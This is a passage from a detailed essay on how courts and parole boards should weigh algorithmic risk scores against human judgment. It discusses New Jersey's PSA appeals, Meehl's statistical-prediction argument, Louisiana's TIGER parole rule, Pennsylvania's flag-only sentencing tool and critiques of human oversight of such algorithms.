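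That still appears to be the position. In June 2025 the New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3896* (2025) described the 2022 scheme as current law and backed a bill to remove the exceptions, which would extend prima facie weight to any crime involving the use or possession of a firearm. Under a separate amendment that took effect on January 12, 2026, a prosecutor in a gun case may ask for up to seven days before the release decision, instead of the usual 48 hours, to allow for ballistic analysis (Blee, *Notice to the Bar*, 2026). The amendment does not change the weight of the recommendation. LegiList's *S 456* (2026) records a new bill on pretrial detention for firearms offences, introduced on January 13, 2026.

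### What an appeal court can do with reasons

The supreme court decided Travis's appeal together with that of Jonathan Mercedes, whose judge had departed from two recommendations and explained why. Police had charged Mercedes over a road-rage shooting in Camden. When they arrested him three weeks later, they found 349 bags of heroin in the car. In the shooting case he scored 4 for missed court and 4 for a new arrest, with a violence flag. In the drug case he scored 5 and 6. Both assessments advised against release. The judge ordered supervised release, finding the evidence weak in both cases and noting that the drug-case scores were high largely because the tool had counted the shooting as a pending charge.

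Rabner examined each of the judge's reasons. The judge was right about the pending charge. The PSA's definition generally requires something like a future court date, and Mercedes had not yet been taken to court over the shooting when police arrested him for the drugs. A wrong arrest date in the paperwork may have caused the mistake. But the judge should not have treated two drug convictions, for offences a month apart, as one, or discounted the drug evidence because of questions about an informant. The judge also seemed to give little weight to nine missed hearings, and did not explain the doubts about the victim's identification of Mercedes. The justices could not tell how these points had affected the ruling, so they sent the case back.

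The best argument for requiring judges to explain a departure is that their reasons can expose errors. In this case, the judge's reasons revealed an error in the tool's input that would otherwise have kept inflating the score, as well as errors by the judge. An unexplained release order would have hidden all of them. Reasons can also show whether a judge disputes the estimated risk or the threshold for detention.

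A later case shows that a judge can explain a departure, as required, and still be overturned on appeal. In *State of New Jersey v. Ceatta A. Thomas* (2023), an unpublished decision of the New Jersey Appellate Division, police had charged a woman with threatening her neighbour and others with a loaded revolver. She had no criminal record and scored 2 for risk of missing court and 1 for risk of a new arrest, but the gun charges led to a recommendation of no release. The trial judge departed from it, citing the low scores and the absence of a violence flag or pending charges. The judge ordered home detention at her mother's house in another town, without electronic monitoring, and a mental health evaluation after release.

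The same judge had found that she posed a high risk of danger. The appeal judges accepted that finding and asked how the release conditions addressed it. They reasoned that moving her away protected the neighbour but did little to protect anyone else if she had another violent outburst. The judge needed the mental health evaluation before choosing conditions. The PSA could not replace that evaluation, because it does not measure mental illness. The judge's explanation met the formal requirement, and the appeal court could identify its weakness.

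In *C.W.*, *Mercedes* and *Thomas*, the appeal court sent back a decision that departed from the recommendation, but did not order the judge to follow the recommendation. The judges in *Thomas* said expressly that release remained possible. Three appeals by prosecutors are not a representative sample of ordinary practice, but they fit the law's design, which lets a judge reject the recommendation after considering the main facts and giving relevant reasons.

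### Justice Abrahamson's wider duty

The majority in *Loomis* required the judge to name other factors that support the sentence, which a judge can do without discussing the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in her separate opinion, would have required the judge to give a reasoned account, on the record, of the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. She saw this as part of the ordinary duty of Wisconsin judges to explain how they reach a sentence.

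Her duty to give reasons applies whenever a judge uses the tool, whether the judge follows the score or departs from it. A judge who gives weight to a COMPAS score of 9 would have to explain why, as would one who finds the score unconvincing. This would partly address the complaints about unstated weight and double counting.

But judges may not know enough to give such an account. Abrahamson herself complained that the Wisconsin justices did not understand COMPAS well, and that the lawyers in the case could answer few of their questions about it. A trial judge with a crowded calendar is in a worse position, especially when the developer keeps the formula secret. Many judges would probably copy the cautions that Wisconsin already prints in every report, which would formally satisfy the duty but add nothing about the defendant. For the duty to work as Abrahamson intended, judges would need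 a tool they can inspect, or at least evidence of how accurate its predictions are for local people.

### Stock reasons and a one-sided burden

New Jersey judges also hear so many detention cases that they are likely to give stock reasons. They held 14,016 detention hearings in 2017, according to figures Rabner cites. Even an order from a detention appeal, published by New Jersey Courts, contains lines that would fit almost any case. These lines list the statutory factors in the statute's own words and record the pretrial recommendation with an X beside "release" and a blank beside "not release".

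Worse, the written order in *Thomas* declared that the charges created a presumption of detention and that the defendant had rebutted it. The Appellate Division pointed out that no such presumption applied, because she was not charged with murder and did not face a life sentence. The passage reads like standard wording that nobody removed. If so, the order recorded a step in the reasoning that the law did not require and the judge may never have taken.

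Stock reasons can also protect a decision from review. After the 2018 ruling in *Mercedes*, some detained defendants could ask for a new hearing, but only if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation based on the charge. Grant (2018), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, told courts that defendants did not qualify if the order clearly set out several grounds. A defendant whose judge had added one line about the seriousness of the offence therefore could not get a new hearing this way, whether or not that line had influenced the decision.

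Supporters could reply that even a stock reason takes a moment's thought, and that a judge who cannot find one may reconsider. This is plausible, and it is the main ground for thinking the duty discourages careless departures. But a judge can also decide first and look for a reason afterwards. The written statement in *C.W.* came a week after the ruling, after the prosecutor had appealed. None of these cases shows whether writing reasons changed a judge's decision.

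The more serious objection is that the duty to give reasons makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Justice Barry Albin raised it in a separate opinion in *Mercedes*. The law presumes that a person charged with first-degree robbery will be released, but the framework recommends detention because of that charge. A judge who follows the legal presumption must therefore explain the decision in writing. Albin called this a "lingering effect" of the framework and hoped that the court would reconsider the framework's design.

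How much this matters depends on what the recommendation is based on. If it is based on a good forecast, making it slightly harder to depart from may prevent errors by judges who are tired or who trust their impressions too much. If it is based on a list of charges, as in *C.W.* and *Travis*, the same difficulty pushes judges towards detaining people with low scores, which the statistical tool does not justify.

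Other rules partly offset the imbalance. Every detention order must rest on findings that an appeal court can review. According to Sabatino, a defendant has a right to appeal against detention, while a prosecutor needs the appeal court's permission to challenge a release. A judge who follows a recommendation to detain therefore still faces scrutiny, but the appeal court reviews the case for detention as a whole, and the judge need not justify following the recommendation.

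A duty to explain both agreement and disagreement would take more of a judge's time, and with thousands of hearings a year, judges might use more stock phrases. It would also cover cases that the present rule misses, such as Travis's. The judge who detained him gave six grounds, including the violence of the offence, the fingerprint evidence and the recommendation itself. In Rabner's account, Travis's two scores of 1 were not among the six, and section 23 did not require the judge to mention them because the judge had followed the recommendation.

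## Third position: the score prevails unless a narrow exception applies

New Jersey's law is based on the assumption that a judge with a good reason should be free to reject a recommendation. But before the PSA or COMPAS existed, psychologists found that experts who depart from a sound formula usually make the forecast worse. They concluded that experts should do so only in rare and obvious cases.

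### Meehl and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways to make predictions about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the recorded facts the same way every time. Many of Meehl's colleagues saw no need to choose between them because they thought a sensible practitioner would use both.

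Meehl took up the problem in his 1957 paper *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* If the expert and the formula agree, using both changes nothing. If they disagree, the practitioner can act on only one of them. In a 1996 review, Grove and Meehl gave the example of a dental school applicant who is predicted to do well by an equation and badly by the dean's committee. The school cannot both admit him and reject him. A court could try to avoid the choice by averaging the judge's estimate with the tool's, but an average is itself a formula, and somebody has to choose the weights. The justices in *Loomis* called the score one factor among several but did not specify how much weight each factor should get.

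Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with 90%. The equation omits broken legs because they are so rare that the sample used to build it contained none.

The example is persuasive because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, the effect on a person's movements is close to certain, and nobody needs a doubtful theory to connect the two. Most hunches lack these features. Meehl said we should use our heads when a case is that clear, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

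This is a demanding test. In the earlier example, one judge ordered detention because a witness reported a threat. That report would probably fail the test, because the defendant may deny the threat and many people who make threats never carry them out. Evidence that the defendant had become paralysed since his last arrest would be closer to the broken-leg example.

### What the comparative studies found

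The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl knew of concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the outcomes of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, counted how many were favourable in each case, and compared the count with the opinions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, which a judge cannot do.

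Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies in which people and formulas made predictions about the same cases. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the human experts were clearly more accurate in 8. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout call this the most definitive case for their Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. The rule holds that, on the same evidence, formulas are at least as reliable as human experts at social prediction and typically more so. In many of the studies, the experts had more information than the formulas and were still not more accurate. Grove and Meehl attributed the 8 exceptions to a combination of chance and the experts' extra information.

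Nearly half the studies ended in a rough tie, so the evidence that a formula will seldom do worse is stronger than the evidence that it will do much better. Most of the studies also come from medicine and psychology. The accuracy of judges' own overrides is a separate question with its own evidence.

A contest between an expert and a formula also differs from court, where the judge sees the tool's answer before deciding. In 1989 Meehl, with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust, described an experiment closer to the judge's position. Clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule classified 83% of the cases correctly, while experienced clinicians working from the same results got 58% right. When experienced clinicians saw the rule's answers, they reached 75%. The answers helped, but the clinicians would have done better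 by copying every one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions.

### How often an override has to be right

Simple arithmetic explains why too many exceptions do harm. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions of rearrest and 700 are right. A judge overrides 100 of the 1,000. Each time the tool was wrong, the override turns an error into a correct prediction, and each time the tool was right, it does the reverse. If the tool was wrong in w of the 100 cases, the number of correct predictions changes by

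w − (100 − w) = 2w − 100

This is positive only if w is more than 50. The formula does not include the tool's overall record. A judge who picked her 100 cases at random would catch about 30 errors, because the tool is wrong 30% of the time, and the number of correct predictions would fall from 700 to 660. If she caught 60 errors, it would rise to 720. She has to find a group of cases in which the tool is wrong more often than it is right, and knowing that it is often wrong isn't enough to do that.

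Finding such a group becomes harder as the tool improves. If the tool were right in 960 of 1,000 cases, it would make only 40 errors. A judge who made 100 overrides and caught all 40 would still replace 60 correct predictions with wrong ones, for a net loss of 20. If she made only ten overrides and eight were genuine broken legs, she would correct eight errors and introduce two, for a net gain of six.

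The break-even figure of 50 treats all errors as equally bad. If they aren't, the direction of the override matters. Take 100 cases in which the tool predicted no offence and the judge detained the defendant anyway. In w of them the tool was wrong, so the judge prevented a wrongful release, with its harm of C_R. In the others she caused a needless detention, with its harm of C_D. Her overrides do more good than harm if

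w × C_R > (100 − w) × C_D

which means that w/100 must exceed C_D / (C_D + C_R), the same threshold as for detention itself. For overrides from detention to release the costs change places, and w/100 must exceed C_R / (C_D + C_R).

| Relative harm of the two errors | Tool errors needed in 100 overrides from release to detention | Tool errors needed in 100 overrides from detention to release |
|---|---|---|
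| Equally bad | 51 or more | 51 or more |
| Wrongful release twice as bad | 34 or more | 67 or more |
| Needless detention three times as bad | 76 or more | 26 or more |

A judge can therefore improve accuracy and still do harm. Suppose a wrongful release is twice as bad as a needless detention, and a judge releases 100 people who the tool predicted would offend. If the tool was wrong about 60 of them, she is right about 20 more people than the tool was. But she prevents only 60 units of harm by avoiding 60 needless detentions, and causes 80 by wrongly releasing the other 40 people.

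The arithmetic also assumes that the tool predicts "yes" only when an offence is more likely than not, and courts' tools often don't work that way. The label "High Risk for Violence", as noted earlier, is correct for only 8 to 17% of the people who receive it. If a judge released 100 of them, at least 83 would commit no violent offence, which is more than both 51 and 67. She could accept the formula's percentage and reject only the label, or the recommendation that officials attached to it. Meehl's argument gives her a reason to defer to the tool's estimate of risk, but not to someone else's view of how much risk justifies jail.

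### From a better forecast to a legal presumption

Some legal scholars want to turn the psychologists' finding into a rule. The law professor Christopher Slobogin makes the case most directly. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), he argues that the results of well-validated tools should usually determine what happens to a defendant before trial, because they are more likely to be accurate than a judge's decision. He expects this reform to reduce pretrial detention significantly without producing racially disparate results. His book *Just Algorithms* sets out a wider programme for using risk tools to reduce imprisonment.

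The proposal gives this weight only to well-validated tools. In a separate paper, Slobogin sets three principles for risk assessment: fit (the tool must address the relevant legal question), validity and fairness. The PSA's missed-court scale failed its local check in Pennington County, so it would be a poor candidate there. Because the results should govern only "under most circumstances", a judge could still depart from them in some cases.

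A narrow legal exception based on Meehl's test could require the party opposing the result to prove a specific fact, show that the tool left it out or recorded it wrongly, and show that it moves the risk across the threshold. New Jersey requires an explanation but does not require this proof.

This kind of test would give different results across the New Jersey cases. Jonathan Mercedes would pass easily because his pending charge was wrongly counted. C.W.'s juvenile record would be harder, because nobody offered figures on how often people with such a record offend on release. Hassan Travis had the lowest possible scores, so he would probably have been released without needing an exception. Slobogin would give presumptive weight to the forecast, not the charge, which helps explain why he expects fewer people in jail.

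At sentencing, where risk is only one concern, Slobogin (2021) would set a range of sentences based on what the offender deserves and have an expert parole board use risk tools to decide the nature and length of the sentence within it. This leaves room for punishment as well as prevention, but much of the dispute would shift to how wide the range should be. The wider the range, the more the score could matter, and in a range of two to twenty years it could affect the sentence more than the crime does.

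Under a presumption, someone must still decide whether an exception applies. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) therefore discusses presumptive risk assessment and automation as separate ways to regulate how courts use these tools. Louisiana's parole law is much closer to automation.

### Louisiana's TIGER rule

The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* lets the state's parole board grant parole "only if" the prisoner meets every condition on a list. One condition is a low-risk designation from a validated tool approved by the head of the corrections department. The department uses TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. If TIGER rates a prisoner as moderate or high risk, the board cannot parole him even if every member wants to.

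The rule took effect on August 1, 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists the other conditions, which include 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them. Every member of the panel must also vote for release. The low-risk clause is older, and the Louisiana Legislature's marked-up bill, *SB NO. 5*, changes its letter but not its wording. Earlier law had let some prisoners win parole by a majority vote if they met certain benchmarks, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Lawmakers therefore appear to have turned a condition for parole by majority vote into a condition for any parole. Another 2024 law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1 of that year, so the TIGER rule mainly affects people who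 were already in prison.

ProPublica reported in 2025 that the corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University had built TIGER for a different purpose, to work out which classes or counselling a prisoner needed, with a $1.75 million federal grant. The score is based mostly on facts a prisoner can no longer change, such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole revocations, and does not count anything he has done in prison to reform himself. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some could not get parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

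The statute limits when the board may grant parole and does not mention hearings, but in practice prisoners whose scores disqualify them no longer get a hearing. Calvin Alexander, aged 70, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and he had a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible. An old parole violation, for drinking and staying out after curfew, was probably one reason for the rating.

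Alexander is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. His case resembles Meehl's example but is less decisive, because selling drugs takes less mobility than going to the cinema. Still, someone could have weighed his condition against his record, and the Louisiana statute does not allow this.

Before 2024 the board could release someone despite his TIGER rating. In 2021 it considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong, the prison's warden praised his efforts, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove that the board saw something TIGER didn't capture. In an example from ProPublica's experts, if 40 out of 100 people in a risk group reoffend, the other 60 will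 succeed regardless of who decides to release them.

#### Fewer hearings and fewer paroles

By Verite News's count, the board paroled 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and paroles per 100 hearings fell from about 48 to about 26. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles, so roughly three-quarters of the drop comes from the board holding fewer hearings and the rest from it granting parole less often.

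The score accounts for an unknown part of this. Between August 1 and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores, not counting prisoners who never got a hearing date. The same law also required a longer period of good behaviour and a unanimous vote, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says that reforms in 2017 had enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners and that the board had already worked through much of that pool.

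State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the 2024 bill, defended it mainly as a way to clear a backlog of unrealistic applications, but ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The record also does not suggest that the old board was releasing people carelessly. In the corrections department's 2023 figures, 22.2% of parolees reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full terms. Supervision after release may explain some of that gap, but the board was at least not choosing the people most likely to reoffend.

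#### The law in 2025 and 2026

Legislators amended section 574.2 twice in 2025 and kept the low-risk condition both times. A low-risk determination also remains a requirement for people who committed their crimes as juveniles, under a law in force since August 1, 2026 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest ACT 425 (HB 280)*, 2026). In May 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described a parole board that had largely lost its power to an algorithm. It cites a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation, that the rollback of parole as a whole will double the prison population by 2034.

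The main legal argument against the rule is that it increases punishment for crimes already committed, which the US Constitution forbids. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and that the new law takes it away from people who cannot improve their scores. The state could answer that parole was always discretionary. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court asked whether a change to parole rules created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The figures from Louisiana would help a prisoner show such a risk, but no court appears to have ruled on the argument.

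The Louisiana rule also differs from what Meehl and Slobogin propose in that the score binds the board in one direction only. A moderate score rules out parole, but the board can still refuse a prisoner whose score is low. In August 2025 four of five board members voted to parole Ray Soileau, whose mother and local assistant police chief had both spoken in his support. The fifth thought he was a danger to his family, and that one vote was enough to refuse him parole. If the board was following its own rule, Soileau must have had a low TIGER score to reach a vote.

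### Unrecorded facts, group rates and uncorrected errors

Keith Jones, a former board member, asked about the new law, "Why have a parole board?" His question applies to any rule that makes a score decisive, and the usual answer is that people know things that aren't recorded in databases.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) roughly measure how often that happens. They studied over 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they built a large set of simple decision trees that matched the magistrate's rulings about as well as such trees could, then looked for rulings that none of the trees reproduced. These made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers checked a sample of these rulings by hand and traced each one to an error in the data, charges outside the county, or details that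 came up in the case but were not in the database.

A third of a caseload is far more than Meehl's "very, very seldom". But the trees predicted magistrates' decisions, not defendants' behaviour, so the study cannot show that the unrecorded details were worth acting on. A supporter of the presumption would add that data errors and missing charges call for better records, which would help the formula as much as the judge. Such a supporter could also argue that a binding score would at least treat two people with the same recorded facts alike, whereas magistrates agreed with one another in similar cases only about 55% of the time, and a single magistrate ruled the same way about 76% of the time.

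Another objection is that a group rate can't be applied to an individual defendant. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied with the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play, with a choice between a gun holding one bullet and a gun holding five, would not consider the choice arbitrary just because they would play only once. Experienced judges also rely on groups, because their experience comes from other defendants' cases.

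The reply is convincing about prediction, but it does less to answer the due process complaint that Loomis raised. A defendant who asks for an individual decision may want a chance to answer the case against him, and a more accurate table would not give him one. He keeps some of that chance under a presumption with a real exception, but Louisiana's rule leaves him none at the point where the score applies.

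The objection about errors is the most practical. Manchanda and colleagues, who say they do not want algorithms to replace judges, note that errors in criminal justice records are common and give wrong data as one reason people will always need recourse to a human. Supporters of the formula can accept this and keep most of their position. Correcting a wrong date or removing someone else's conviction and then recalculating the score is not an override, because the score still determines the outcome. A court could allow such corrections freely and remain strict about everything else.

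Section 574.2 contains no procedure for a prisoner to contest his designation, and Louisiana law generally gives him no appeal when the board refuses parole. Alexander said officials told him he could not change his score. Correcting a prisoner's file would not fix a flaw in the formula either. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, objects that TIGER's use of work history counts against people who grew up where jobs were scarce, and that its use of drug convictions counts against Black prisoners, whose neighbourhoods police patrol more heavily. If convictions partly reflect where police patrol, the tool may overstate some prisoners' risk even when every entry in their files is true. The statute requires a "validated" tool but does not specify how accurate it must be, or for whom, and a board that doubted the tool would have no power to act on that doubt.

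## Fourth position: change the procedure, by a second look or by withholding the score

The first three positions settle in advance whether the judge or the score prevails. Some reformers would change the procedure instead. They might treat an unusual score, or a disagreement between the judge and the score, as a reason to gather more information before anyone decides. Or they might withhold the score from the judge, or exclude it from court altogether.

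### Pennsylvania's flag without a score

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk tool for judges. Over the next nine years the Commission published five proposals. The fourth would have given judges a summary of the risk factors, the person's risk category and the reoffending rate for each score. The fifth, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), removed the summary and all the risk labels.

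That idea came from an opponent of the tool, the Pennsylvania Bar Association, whose delegates had voted unanimously to ask the Commission to reject it. The association added that if the aim was to get fuller reports to judges, the judges did not need to see the score. They might guess that it was high or low, but without a number the guess would do the defendant less harm. WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019) reports that the Commission approved the formula by 7 votes to 2 that September, over objections that it relied on discriminatory data and could increase the prison population. The formula took effect on July 1, 2020, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still lists it.

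Whoever prepares the sentencing form enters the person's prior record and current convictions in an online system, which scores the person from 0 to 18. The cut-offs the Commission chose in 2019 class a score up to 4 as low, 5 to 11 as typical and 12 or more as high. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, a typical score adds nothing to the form. A low or high score adds the words "Additional Information Recommended", with no indication of whether the score was low or high. The code encourages courts to arrange for the extra information but does not require it.

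A judge who takes the flag as a warning of high risk will usually be wrong. The Commission estimated that about 16% of people would score low and slightly under 5% would score high, so roughly three in four flagged people should be at unusually low risk.

Hiding the label also reduces how accurate the tool needs to be. Master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed an earlier version and found that 48% of the people it rated as high risk did not reoffend, while 16% of those it rated as low risk did. They advised the Commission to use only the low-risk predictions. The Commission kept both, partly because the tool had rated 77% of reoffenders as high risk, and partly because judges would no longer see the label. The second reason is a good one, because a false "high risk" label can lengthen a sentence, whereas a false flag mainly takes up some of a probation officer's time.

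That holds only if someone writes the report and the report is better than the label. In a joint statement with a New York University law centre, the AI Now Institute (2019), which studies the social effects of AI, warned that without full funding the reports would almost certainly go unwritten. The judge would then have a hint without an explanation. The reports could also bring a risk rating back into court. The Commission planned to draw on risk and needs assessments that all but two county probation offices already used, mostly to set caseloads. AI Now objected that a tool built for setting caseloads may weigh facts differently from one built for sentencing, and that mistakes matter less in setting caseloads than in sentencing.

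Withholding the score also disadvantages defendants. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, describe public scepticism during the tool's development about procedural fairness, due process and racial and gender bias. A defendant who never learns his risk category will find it hard to dispute. The Commission had published its scoring method, so a lawyer could work out the category by hand, but a judge could do the same.

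The Commission expected about 9,750 flagged cases a year. Counties that already assessed people after sentencing could assess them before it instead, which would limit the increase in assessments to 11%. This is manageable at sentencing because a judge can wait for a report, but a bail judge may have only a few minutes for each case. If a bail court flagged a similar share of defendants, about one in five, a judge with 40 hearings a day would need about eight extra reports. Each of those defendants would either wait in jail for the report or be released before it arrived.

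### Asking for the judge's view first

Pennsylvania's flag does not detect disagreement, because the judge has not yet expressed a view. A procedure that responds to disagreement has to record the judge's view. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, surveys laws and experiments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and cites evidence that people can make better use of an algorithm if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

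In a bail hearing, the clerk would hold back the score until the judge had heard both sides and written down a provisional decision and an estimate of the risk as a percentage. If the decision and the score agreed, the judge would sign the order. If not, she would compare her estimate with the tool's and look again. If hers was far higher, she should look for a fact the tool missed, or admit that she was relying on an impression. If the two estimates matched, the dispute would be about the threshold or the aim, and rereading the file would not settle it.

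This might add half a minute to every hearing and several minutes to those where the judge and the score disagree. It would also change the order of argument, since lawyers who have seen the score will want to cite it. And a judge who has just committed to a decision may defend it instead of reconsidering.

### Sending conflicts to a second judge

Some agencies already require a worker to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk tool to decide which reports to investigate. He thinks the practice deserves testing but does not claim it works.

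A court could send each conflict to another judge, who would read the file, the score and the first judge's reasons. Suppose judges disagreed with the recommendation in a fifth of New Jersey's 14,016 detention hearings in 2017, and each review took ten minutes. That would mean about 2,800 reviews and 467 hours of judges' time, not counting the time to write the reasons or hear from the lawyers.

The harder problem is deciding what to do with the defendant for the day or two before a second judge is free. Any rule for that period temporarily settles the disagreement. The court could detain the defendant in every such case, release him in every such case, or let the first judge's order stand, which means the judge prevails over the score during the review.

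A second judge also has their own habits. If judges elsewhere disagree as often as the Harris County magistrates did, many reviews would end in a reversal simply because a different person had read the file. A second review could still be useful if the reviewer knew something relevant or was less tired, but a reversal alone would not show that the first judge had been wrong.

### Giving advice only where it helps

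Another design withholds advice from the judge in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a manager choosing whom to hire. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend against it or make no recommendation. They assume that advice can only move a person towards the recommended action. The manager therefore either follows the advice or does what he would have done without it.

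It follows that advice matters only in cases where the person would comply, and helps only if it is right more often than that person would have been alone. In simplified form, with both kinds of error counted equally, let c be the share of cases in which judges would comply. Let e_T be the tool's error rate in those cases and e_J the error rate of the unaided judges. Giving advice changes the overall error rate by

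c × (e_T − e_J)

Suppose that in one type of case judges alone would be wrong 40% of the time and the tool 30%, and that judges follow the tool's advice half the time. The advice then cuts the error rate by half of the 10-point difference, or 5 percentage points. In another type of case, judges alone would be wrong 20% of the time and the tool still 30%. If judges again follow the advice half the time, it raises the error rate by 5 points, so the court should withhold the score.

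McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea online with people who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. People did best with an algorithm designed to influence them only when they were uncertain. With its help, they did better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone. In an earlier review they cite, a person with an algorithm outperformed both the person and the algorithm working alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

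Withholding the score in some cases would take no time in a hearing, but the court would first have to learn which kinds of case its judges get wrong without help. That would take a great deal of work, and the court can observe reoffending only among the people its judges release. Judges might also draw conclusions from a missing score. Pennsylvania already does not report typical scores, but it chose those cases because the scores fall in the middle, and nobody has shown that judges need less help with them.

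### Green's case against relying on the judge as a safeguard

Green thinks better design might improve human oversight but doubts it can fix the main problem. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including the rulings in *Malenchik* and *Loomis*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Nearly all are based on the assumption that people can catch the algorithm's mistakes.

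Green argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption for all three kinds of policy:

- A ban on solely automated decisions does not affect courts where a judge already signs the order, and a judge who approves every recommendation without thinking would satisfy it.
- Discretion helps only if people can tell good predictions from bad ones. In most of the experiments he reviews, they reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice, although a minority of judges do seem to override well.
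- Policies on "meaningful" oversight generally want the person to be free to disagree, to understand the tool and to consider everything relevant. Judges already have the first of these. Explanations can make people trust a tool more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

One reason to expect these failures is that an agency usually adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find the tool's errors. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. A score can also change how a judge weighs risk. In experiments with simulated cases, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, a change people would find hard to notice in themselves.

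Green also argues that if the judge is supposed to catch errors, officials can adopt a tool they admit is flawed and blame the judge when it fails. In his example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The city's police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He argues that the justices in *Loomis* worried about the accuracy of COMPAS and its effect on due process, then relied on the judge's discretion to solve both problems. Judges cannot do that by reading a list of cautions. Green thinks the justices should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough to show to a judge, and whether any such tool should be able to change a sentence.

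He would therefore require an agency to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool becomes. Then it would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs, and whether open and rigorous tests show that the tool is reliable enough for the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion, a person would decide alone by default, even when the tool is reliable. To use the tool in such a decision, the agency would have to show that people make better decisions with it, by testing it first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners such as judges. The public or an elected body would review the agency's written justification and could reject it. Green's model for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

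Pennsylvania did part of this. The Commission published its proposals, held public hearings and changed the tool in response, and the legislature could have rejected the result. But the Commission asked the Carnegie Mellon students to check only the tool's validity, accuracy and fairness, and that check would not show whether judges pass better sentences when they see a flag.

Green's evidence supports the claim that judges are poor safeguards more strongly than it supports withholding scores from them. He accepts that advice can improve people's predictions, even though they usually go wrong when they depart from it. The clinicians in the brain dysfunction experiment fit this pattern. If only accuracy matters, their results could support binding them to the rule or letting them see it, but not hiding it. Green's case for a default of human judgment therefore has to rest on his other arguments,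 especially the need for discretion and the question of who is accountable for a bad tool.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Some critics would reject a risk score even if judges used it perfectly. According to Green, critics of pretrial tools point to injustices that would remain or get worse if the tools became more accurate.

AI Now and the New York University centre make this argument about sentencing. Their objection, like Stevenson's to TIGER, starts from unequal policing. Pennsylvania's tool counts criminal history, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce any racial difference in whom the police arrest. They wanted the Commission to show that its tool would reduce racial disparities and imprisonment, and they still opposed the tool after the Commission removed the labels. They think the assessment should identify the support a person needs to stay out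 of the criminal justice system. The argument about arrests also applies to the PSA, because most of its nine factors record past contact with the courts.

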